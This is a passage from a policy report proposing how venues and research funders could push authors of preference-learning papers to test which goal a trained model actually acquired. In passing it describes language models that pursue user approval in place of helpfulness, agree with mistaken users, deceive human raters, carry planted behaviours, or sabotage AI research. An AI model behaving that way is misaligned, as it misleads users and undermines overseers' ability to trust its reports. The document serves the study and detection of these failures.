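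*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has the most favourable rules for a goal test. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers ask whether convincing evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. They cannot reject a paper because it misses the state of the art or lacks novelty. If a claim goes beyond the evidence, the authors can run more experiments or narrow the claim. Publishing in TMLR can also lead to a conference presentation. Of the 88 journal papers that NeurIPS (2026) selected for its Journal Track, 64 came from TMLR.

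Reviewers don't always follow instructions, and some instructions could count against a paper that tests its model's goals. ICML's rating scale, for example, gives "limited evaluation" as a weakness that can limit a paper to a weak accept. A reviewer could apply that phrase to a paper that reports only one win rate, even if it also includes a careful goal test.

### A checklist line

Venues could add a checklist line that lets authors either test the acquired goal or limit their claim. This would work against the habit of copying an earlier paper's evaluation, because authors would have to consider what that evaluation leaves out. The line might read:

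Conferences and journals could add a checklist question for papers that say training made a model more aligned, honest, helpful or safe, or that otherwise describe what the model aims to do. Other papers would answer NA. A paper that makes such a claim would have to meet one of two requirements. The first is to name a rival goal that fits the training labels about as well, explain why it fits, and report what the model does in cases where the two goals call for different behaviour. The second is to state in the abstract what was measured, who or what judged it and on which prompts, add that the study did not test which goal the model acquired, and remove any broader claim. Reviewers should not lower a paper's score for taking the second option.

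Conferences could require papers that claim better alignment to either show which goal the model acquired or state that they didn't test it. Suppose a paper called *Better Alignment with Tempered DPO* trains an 8B model on 60,000 pairs labelled by an LLM judge. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is 48%, against 43% for ordinary DPO, and the abstract concludes that tempering makes models better aligned. These results don't show which goal the model acquired, because a policy that aims to write what such judges like could have gained the same five points. The authors could meet the requirement in about ten minutes by taking "Better Alignment" out of the title and rewriting the conclusion: "An LLM judge preferred our model's answers to the baseline's in 48% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, against 43% for DPO. We did not test which goal the model acquired."

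To make a claim about honesty, the authors can test both policies on factual questions from users who are wrong, right or undecided about the answer. Suppose ordinary DPO corrects 350 of 500 mistaken users and the new method corrects 310, while both agree with nearly all the users who are right. The new policy would win more comparisons but also agree more often with people who are wrong. The 95% confidence interval for that eight-point difference is about plus or minus six points. With one training run of each method, the authors could report a difference between these two policies but not between the methods.

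Earlier checklists had modest effects. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklist responses from four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors reported details such as hyperparameters and summary statistics more often than before the checklist, though the improvement may have stalled after the first conferences. Part of the improvement may not be real, because researchers had checked the older papers by hand but relied on the later authors' own answers.

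These checklists mostly required facts the authors already had, such as the number of parameters in a model, whereas a goal test can take weeks of new work. The evidence therefore gives some reason to hope that authors would word their claims more carefully, but little reason to expect many of them to choose A. Option B also suits the purpose of the NeurIPS checklist better. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that they wanted to burden authors as little as possible and had framed most questions in terms of transparency.

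Some authors would comply in name only. In the data from the language-processing conferences, acceptance rates rose with the number of "yes" answers, but papers with "yes" for every answer fell below the trend. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of those answers didn't match the papers. With the new line, authors might choose A and name a rival goal that nobody would take seriously, so they should have to explain how that goal fits the labels. Others might choose B and leave "alignment" in the title. Software could help catch the second problem. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 of an assistant that checks papers against the checklist.

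NeurIPS could test the line before adopting it, since its program chairs already run randomised experiments on the review process, according to its handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026). The chairs could show the line to authors for a random half of the preference-learning submissions. If the line raised the share of papers with a goal test from 2% to 10%, an experiment with about 140 papers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the change. But authors would need to see the line months before the deadline to have time to run a goal test, and the chairs don't know that early who will submit. An experiment in the final week could still measure whether the line changes the wording of abstracts.

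The line requires more testing for stronger claims, which avoids most of the risk that a compulsory test would shut out groups with little compute. A group that claims nothing beyond its win rate has nothing more to do. A group that says how its policy treats mistaken users needs only the policies it has already trained and less than $100 of compute. Only a claim that the *method* teaches honesty requires control data and several training runs.

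Venues could require authors either to test their model's goals or to state that they did not. Testing takes staff time, which a lone doctoral student can spare less easily than a large laboratory, and reviewers might come to see a goal test as the mark of a serious paper whatever their instructions say. Venues could compare how often they accept papers from small and large groups before and after the change. They should expect most authors to choose the statement because it is so much easier. Goal tests would then stay rare, but readers would at least know which papers lack one.

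### Counting a goal test as an evaluation

Authors have little reason to spend weeks on a goal test if reviewers respond by asking for another win-rate comparison. A venue could add two sentences to its reviewer guide: "A test that distinguishes between two goals consistent with the training data counts fully as evaluation. Reviewers should not ask for another preference benchmark in its place unless a claim in the paper depends on that benchmark."

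Reviewers may undervalue this kind of work. Magnusson and colleagues found that submissions that collected new data had an acceptance rate 5.1 percentage points lower than other submissions. Separating cases are usually new data too. The comparison is loose, since many of those submissions probably had a dataset as their main contribution, whereas a goal test would be one experiment in a paper about a method. The gap could also reflect differences in paper quality.

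This guidance would add no work for authors and might save them a benchmark run. Reviewers would have more to do, because they would have to judge whether the rival goal fits the labels. They should still expect each paper to report one win rate. Otherwise, authors whose method did badly on AlpacaEval could leave out the score and offer a token goal test instead.

The guidance should also discourage reviewers from demanding a full goal test after submission. ICLR tells reviewers to keep requests for extra experiments limited in scope. The ICLR 2026 discussion period lasted about three weeks, and NeurIPS gave authors five days to prepare their first response. A test with new training runs takes about eight weeks by the estimate above, so a reviewer who finds an unsupported claim should usually ask the authors to narrow it. A small test on already trained policies may be feasible, and ICLR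 allows a tenth page during the discussion for new results.

To see whether the guidance works, a venue could give it to a random half of the reviewers of papers that contain a goal test, then compare how many in each half ask for another preference benchmark. Acceptance decisions would be a poor measure because they vary widely by chance. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) describe a 2014 experiment in which two groups of NeurIPS reviewers assessed the same papers. When each group had to accept 22.5% of the papers, they disagreed on 57% of the accepted papers.

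### Releasing checkpoints and training data

If authors released their checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and preference comparisons, specialists elsewhere could run goal tests that the original group had no time or skill to run. NeurIPS already lists weights among the materials that authors should make accessible for outside scrutiny when they release their work, but it only encourages the release of code and data. A venue could make release the default for accepted preference-learning papers and ask authors who decline to give a reason.

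NeurIPS tried something similar in 2019, when it began to expect accepted papers to provide code by the final-version deadline. About 40% of authors reported that they had provided code at submission, but Pineau and colleagues found that reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those submissions. Reviewers may have overlooked code in some of the others. By the final version, 74.4% of papers had a link to code. These figures don't show how much the policy affected code sharing, because there was no comparison group and the final figure covers only accepted papers.

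Reviewers reported that code was available in 5,298 cases, that they looked at it in 2,255 and that it was useful in 1,315. A reviewer can learn something from looking at code for a few minutes, but learning anything from model weights requires running an experiment, so the benefit of releasing checkpoints would depend much more on what people do after publication.

Weights are also harder to share. An 8B model takes up 16 gigabytes, while NeurIPS accepts supplementary files up to 100 megabytes, so authors would have to host the model elsewhere without revealing their names. Some companies will refuse to release models or comparisons. But companies raised a similar objection to the code policy, and most industry submissions reported providing code by the final deadline.

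A release can also be useless to outside testers if authors upload weights from a different training run or leave out part of the data. Someone could check the weights by repeating the paper's AlpacaEval run for about $60, but comparisons missing from the data would be harder to notice. After two years, the venue could count how many released policies outsiders had tested for their goals. If the number were close to zero, that would show that lack of access had not been the main obstacle.

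### Registered reports

A group may spend weeks on a goal test and find that its method made the model worse, or get a result too mixed to interpret. Either outcome could make the paper harder to publish. Researchers can't easily avoid this risk because nobody knows the true goal in advance, but a journal can remove it by accepting the study before the results exist.

*Reforming research funding* (2025) describes registered reports, in which researchers first submit their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analyses. If the plan passes peer review, the journal accepts it in principle and later publishes the study whatever the results. In preference learning, it would make sense to register the test once the method is ready. The plan would specify both goals, the training data, the test questions, the judge, the number of runs and which results favour which goal. Researchers then couldn't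 choose a rival goal after seeing that the results count against it.

The most relevant evidence on registered reports comes from psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they are less sure of. As in a psychology experiment, researchers can fix the design of a goal test in advance, so the format should help unwelcome results get published. The figures don't show whether more groups would run a goal test in the first place if the format were available.

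Timing is a bigger problem in machine learning. ICML 2026 took three months from the paper deadline to its decisions. Two rounds of that length with an eight-week test between them would take eight months, and by then other groups may have published better methods. A journal such as TMLR, which reviews papers throughout the year, could handle two stages more easily. *Reproducibility*, a 2025 paper on AI governance, recommends preregistration overall but notes that it can make projects longer and more stressful for researchers. Reviewing the plan first may also save some effort. *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026) points out that researchers receive feedback before they collect any data. Before a group pays for training, a reviewer could tell it that its rival goal doesn't fit the labels.

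Venues could start with ordinary preregistration, in which researchers publish a plan but no journal commits to publishing the result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that venues at least ask authors whether they preregistered a study and, if they didn't, why not. Preregistration would make it harder to change the plan quietly, but a group could still choose not to publish a test that went badly.

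A plan can also exist without anyone enforcing it. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a program written to enforce preregistration in its own project. The researchers later discovered that they hadn't connected the program to the project, and they found no evidence that it had ever run. A journal would have to compare each finished paper with its plan. It should also publish the number of accepted plans that never became papers, because a high number would mean that disappointing results were still going unpublished.

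### A track, an award or a shared suite

Researchers who specialise in evaluation or interpretability need somewhere to publish tests of other people's methods. One option is the NeurIPS Evaluations & Datasets track, the successor to the datasets and benchmarks track that opened in 2021. For 2026, NeurIPS accepts audits and stress tests of evaluations in this track, and tells reviewers that exposing failure modes can count as original. A paper that tested the goals taught by five published DPO variants could fit there. It would be harder to publish in the main track's category for negative results, because the result has to contradict a popular belief, and reviewers might not be surprised that a chat model agrees with its users.

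A separate track gives evaluation work credit, but it could also let developers of new methods leave goal tests to others. More evaluation papers wouldn't guarantee better evaluations, since nearly half of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave no evidence that their benchmarks were valid. The track would be working if main-track papers on new methods began to use its tests.

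An award for the best goal test inside a method paper would keep method development and goal testing together. It would need only a small committee and perhaps a prize, but few groups would spend eight weeks on a goal test for a small chance of winning.

A shared test suite could save authors much more work, since they would no longer have to write their own cases. Because the cases that separate two goals depend on the training labels, the organisers would have to supply training data as well as questions. They might build five preference datasets, each consistent with two goals, and a control version of each. A group would use its method to train an 8B model on each of the ten datasets, with three seeds, and submit the 30 policies for testing on hidden questions. At the prices assumed earlier, the training would cost about $360. The results would show which goals the method tends to teach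 on those datasets, but not which goal a policy acquired from the group's own data.

Once reviewers recognised the suite's name, researchers would optimise for it, as they did for AlpacaEval. Someone could add a penalty for agreeing with users and pass every test that distinguishes truthfulness from agreement, yet still have a method that picks the wrong goal whenever the ambiguity is between two other goals. The organisers could limit this by restricting the number of submissions and replacing some of the datasets each year with ones that test new pairs of goals. They would publish the retired datasets for other researchers to study.

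Renewing the test cases would also help measure how much a method has been tuned to the suite. Suppose a method chooses the intended goal in 90% of the published cases and 65% of the new ones, while older methods that nobody tuned to the suite do equally well on both. Most of the 25-point gap is then probably due to tuning. Reporting each pair of goals separately, without an overall average, would make the results less useful for ranking. This would suit the rules for competitions at NeurIPS, which call for scientific insight and lasting resources, "not just a leaderboard".

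A test suite that is easy to run could add to reviewers' work by encouraging papers that merely apply it to one more variant of DPO. The chairs of ICML 2026 are already trying to discourage "thinly sliced contributions" (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*). Keeping the suite useful would be a larger burden, because someone would have to write and check cases for a new pair of goals every year. This takes about three weeks, or $6,000 of staff time by the earlier estimate. Conferences rely largely on volunteers to review papers, so the organisers would probably need outside money to pay for the new cases.

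## What funders could change

Conferences can't pay for much of the staff time that goal tests and a shared suite require, but research funders can. In 2025 and 2026, governments, philanthropies and AI companies offered grants, most of them many times larger than the $17,200 estimated earlier for one test.

### Who pays, and on what terms

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched an international fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications and grants to 60 projects totalling £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. The institute's *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million. Recipients could also get cloud computing, API credits (prepaid use of commercial models) and advice from the institute's researchers.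 The fund is now closed. The institute had planned to take applications again in summer 2026, but has since said that it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, closed its call on the science of trustworthy AI in May 2026. One tier offered up to $1 million and the other $1 million to $5 million or more, for projects of one to three years. Indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, couldn't exceed 10%. Applicants could also ask for GPUs, API credits and help from software engineers. A separate pilot programme on interpretability offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, according to UCSC's *Open call* (2026), a notice to researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

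Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million over five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and the first step was a 300-word expression of interest. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists handling unsolicited proposals and drafting part of a future call among the tasks for people placed with Coefficient Giving's grant-making team.

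Other money goes to people instead of projects. Liu and colleagues' study of 66 values drew on many such sources, including a US National Science Foundation graduate fellowship, a grant from Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 programme, and a Carnegie Mellon centre for AI measurement. Individual authors also had support from a Quebec research agency, the ETH AI Center in Zurich, the Vector Institute and a Canadian research chairs programme. AMD, Google, Carnegie Mellon and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, supplied the computing time. A fellowship can leave more room for an unusual experiment than a grant with fixed deliverables. In its 2025 round, Schmidt Sciences (2025) made 28 AI2050 fellows eligible for more than $18 million, or about $640,000 each on average.

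AI developers also support this work directly. Sheshadri and colleagues' AuditBench lists five of its eleven authors as members of the Anthropic Fellows Program and another five as Anthropic staff. Petri came out of the same programme. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies have also paid into the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, which the four companies founded, took over the fund after its first manager announced its own closure in 2025, according to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

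### How close the calls come to asking for a goal test

Schmidt Sciences comes closest to asking for tests of acquired goals. In its research agenda, it defines a model's goal as "what it reliably steers toward across contexts", which is nearly the definition of an acquired goal. It asks when training replaces an intended goal with a stand-in that works equally well on familiar inputs, such as "user approval" in place of "helpfulness". It also poses a question that a goal-testing project could take up directly: "What evidence would demonstrate genuine learned goal shaping versus improved in-distribution performance?"

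The selection criteria also favour careful tests. Schmidt Sciences warns that a proposal for a new evaluation is unlikely to succeed without a credible argument that the evaluation measures what it should. It also expects applicants to explain what people would learn if the project failed. But neither the agenda nor the criteria require a group that proposes a new training method to test which goals its trained models acquire.

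The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* makes less direct suggestions. It proposes tools that detect when a reward model's scores disagree with separate evaluations, and contests in which researchers look for flaws that others have built into a reward model. These projects would test the reward model, not the policy. The institute also asks whether, when a model does something bad that might be a misunderstanding, researchers could run many variations of the same case to find out if the model is seriously misaligned. This is closer to a goal test, because the variations would be separating cases that distinguish a model that misunderstood the request from one that wanted the bad outcome.

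Some of the institute's grants concern the same problem. Stanford MS&E's *MSE Faculty Among AI Alignment Project Awardees* describes one project on what data an AI system needs to reflect honest human preferences, and another on a mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system. In a third, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli test a training algorithm meant to make it easier to predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach. If the algorithm works, researchers might be able to estimate how likely training is to produce each goal that fits the data, though they would still have to test the finished model.

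Open Philanthropy listed the question of whether language models have stable goals across different inputs, but didn't mark it as one of its favourite topics. It listed deception of human raters separately and didn't mark that as a favourite either.

All these calls are for people who want to work on AI safety. A group developing a faster variant of DPO may never read them, because its money comes from a general research grant, a fellowship or a company. More safety funding could therefore produce many good studies of acquired goals while papers on new training methods still report only win rates. Funders of ordinary machine-learning research have more influence over those papers.

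### Five ways to spend the money

| Instrument | Cause it addresses | Likely waste | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplement that adds a goal test to a funded training project | Staff time | Token tests, or tests the group had already planned | More published goal tests than from similar groups without the money |
| Compute credits | The cost of training and judging | More win-rate runs | Share of credits spent on control models and separating cases |
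| Shared infrastructure | Engineering, and the lack of models with known answers | Tools that only their makers use | New training methods that other groups test with it |
| Joint grants for reward and interpretability researchers | Divided expertise | A partner who contributes only a name | Papers that name a rival goal and alter the model's internals |
| Paid independent tests of published checkpoints | Authors' weak incentive to look for faults in their own methods | Tests of models that nobody uses | Changes that developers or users make because of a result |

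A supplement would cost little compared with most grants. At $20,000, including overheads, it would add 2% to a $1 million award and 40% to one of $50,000. The Alignment Project could have offered one during the four weeks that shortlisted applicants spent revising their proposals with a research sponsor, a stage described in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025). A sponsor could ask any group that planned to train a policy on preferences which other goals would fit its labels, and add money for a test if the group named a plausible one. The money would then be available before the group collected its training data, when building a control set is easiest.

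Compute credits are already common, and funders can hand them out quickly. Open Philanthropy, for example, expected to decide faster on some requests for research expenses such as API access and cloud computing. But in the earlier budget for an 8B model, computing and model fees were only about 7% of the cost, so a group with free compute would still need $16,000 for staff time. Credits are more useful when one study needs hundreds of models, as Liu and colleagues' did, or when the policy has 70 billion parameters. A funder could reserve part of each award for control runs and let unspent credits expire.

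AuditBench and Petri show what shared infrastructure can provide. AuditBench released its 56 models, the training data, the investigator agent and the code for making more models. It also released versions based on Qwen 3 14B, whose weights take up about 28 gigabytes and fit on a single large GPU, unlike those of the main 70B models. Neither AuditBench nor Petri includes the pairs of training sets, one ambiguous and one not, that developers of new methods need most. Hosted access to model internals would help a different group of researchers. A host would keep large open models running and let researchers read or change activations remotely, so that each team didn't have to set up several GPUs for a week's work.

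Software also needs someone to maintain it after the first paper. Anthropic launched Petri, an open evaluation tool, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. In 2026, with the third version, Anthropic handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that people would see the results as neutral, whichever company's model was tested. Petri now sits alongside other open evaluation tools there, but someone still has to pay its maintainers. A philanthropy could fund two or three years of support and judge the result by how many outside groups used Petri on policies they had trained themselves.

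Joint grants would bring together reward-modeling and interpretability researchers, whom funders' own categories may help keep apart. Schmidt Sciences prefers proposals from several lead researchers and laboratories, but three reward-modeling groups would satisfy that preference. It also ran its interpretability pilot separately, with a deadline nine days later, and sought tools that detect and correct deceptive behaviour and outperform baselines. Several years earlier, Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* had listed $16.6 million of grants by research direction, with interpretability under its own heading. A joint grant could require the partners to design the test together and the interpretability partner to predict how changing an activation would change the policy's answers.

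The work may not need two specialists, though. In Liu and colleagues' study, Andy Liu conceived the project and ran both the single-value and multi-value experiments, while Karolina Stańczak ran the clustering. A fellowship that teaches one person to train policies and read activations might achieve as much as a grant that pays two laboratories to cooperate. Joint grants also can't do much about the more basic shortage of separating cases.

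Independent testing is the only one of the five options that doesn't rely on authors to examine their own method. If an outside team costs twice as much as the original group, as assumed earlier, $1 million would pay for 29 tests. The funder could choose half of the methods by how many people use them and the other half at random, so that developers of less popular methods also have a reason to prepare. It should agree on the fee before the test and pay it whatever the result. This works only if authors release their weights and comparisons.

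### One million dollars, two plans

Suppose a funder has $1 million to spend over three years and wants to know which goals new preference-learning methods teach. It could give supplements to individual groups, or pay for one shared suite of training sets and hidden questions, with support staff. The comparison below takes the cost of a test from the earlier budget. The other numbers are guesses, which a funder could replace with its own.

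| Assumption | Supplements | Shared suite |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | $17,200 per test | Two support staff at $120,000 a year each, 15 pairs of goals at $6,000 each, and $90,000 for hosting and judging |
| Indirect costs | 10% | 10% |
| Other costs to the funder | $1,080 per supplement for review | $10,000 for a workshop |
| What $1 million buys | 50 supplements | Three years of the suite |
| Usable results | 80% of supplements, or 40 tests | One from each group that completes the suite |
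| Value of each result | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cost to the group | None | $4,360, for two weeks of work and 30 small training runs |

A suite result gets half the value because it doesn't cover the group's own training data. The two plans are equal when

number of groups × 0.5 = 40

So the suite is the better choice if more than 80 groups complete it in three years, or about 27 a year. If the main conferences publish 300 papers on new preference-learning methods each year, roughly one paper in eleven would have to include it. That seems ambitious for a new benchmark that takes two weeks, but a larger share of the papers discussed here used AlpacaEval.

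The tipping point depends heavily on how much a suite result is worth compared with a custom test. Someone who mainly wants to compare methods might value them equally, which would lower the tipping point to 40 groups, while someone who wants to know about particular policies might value the suite result a quarter as much, which would raise it to 160. Coding agents would also strengthen the case for supplements. If they cut the cost of each test by $4,000, before fees, the same money would buy 64 supplements and 51 usable tests, and the tipping point would be 102 groups.

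The calculation so far does not include the groups' own spending. A supplement costs $25,000 per usable test after allowing for failures, so a suite result of half the value is worth $12,500. Each group spends $4,360 of its own to produce that result, which leaves $8,140 towards the suite's fixed cost of $1 million. About 123 groups would have to use the suite to cover that cost.

The best choice also depends on the budget. A funder with $300,000 couldn't pay the suite's two staff for a year and a half, but could buy 15 supplements. If a funder has $2 million and expects 100 groups to take part, the first million would do more good in the suite and the second in supplements, because it wouldn't make sense to build a second suite for the same users.

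Since demand is so uncertain, a funder could start with ten supplements for $200,000 and require the groups to release their training sets and test questions. At the assumed success rate, this would yield eight tested pairs of goals, more than half of the 15 the suite needs. Before hiring anyone to run the suite, the funder could ask groups to commit to using it. If fewer than 27 groups a year commit, the remaining $800,000 would pay for another 40 supplements.

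### Whose questions get funded

Funders can influence which tests researchers run as well as how many. Open Philanthropy admitted that its list of research areas was biased towards subjects its grant evaluators knew. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately chose areas it thought safety researchers underrated, according to *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*. Both are reasonable ways to choose, but applicants will adapt to either. When about 7% of applications succeed, a group has good reason to propose testing for the rival goal that the funder already worries about.

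A funder could most easily distort a result through the choice of rival goal. A philanthropy concerned about deception might prefer dramatic goals that training rarely produces, while a company might prefer ones that its models have already learned to avoid. One remedy is for each funded test to include two rival goals, one that the research group picks and one that an outside researcher picks after reading the training data. The group would register both before training, and the funder would make the last payment only after the group published the results, whichever goal they favoured.

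Supplements could also pay for tests that would have happened anyway. If half of the 40 usable tests were already planned, the money would add only 20, and a suite whose users were all new to goal testing would need 40 groups, not 80, to add as many. Asking applicants what they would do without the grant is of limited use, since they know which answer will help them. A lottery would give better evidence. For example, the funder could pick 50 of 100 qualifying groups at random. If 40 of the funded groups published a goal test and 5 of the others did, the supplements probably added about 35. The lottery would need little extra money, because the funder couldn't have paid for all 100 anyway. It wouldn't show what the funded researchers would otherwise have done with those eight weeks, which might have been more useful than the test.

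Dependence on developers is harder to avoid. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, and the UK AI Security Institute also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, which limits any one backer's influence over the choice. Researchers also depend on developers' tools, though this is less visible. AuditBench used a "helpful-only" version of Claude Sonnet to write the conversations that planted behaviours in half of its models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate the models. Other researchers can use the finished models, which are based on open weights, but may not be able to make new ones in exactly the same way.

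Petri's new home makes its results easier to trust but doesn't give outsiders more access to commercial models. Researchers can use Petri to talk to a released model, but they can compare versions from before and after preference training only with the developer's cooperation, which Apollo Research had for o3. If funders pay only for tests that don't need this cooperation, they will learn more about small open models than about the models most people use. A company that backs a fund could therefore contribute checkpoints from before and after one stage of preference training, along with a sample of the preference comparisons. The fund's managers, not the company, should decide who tests the checkpoints and whether to publish the results.
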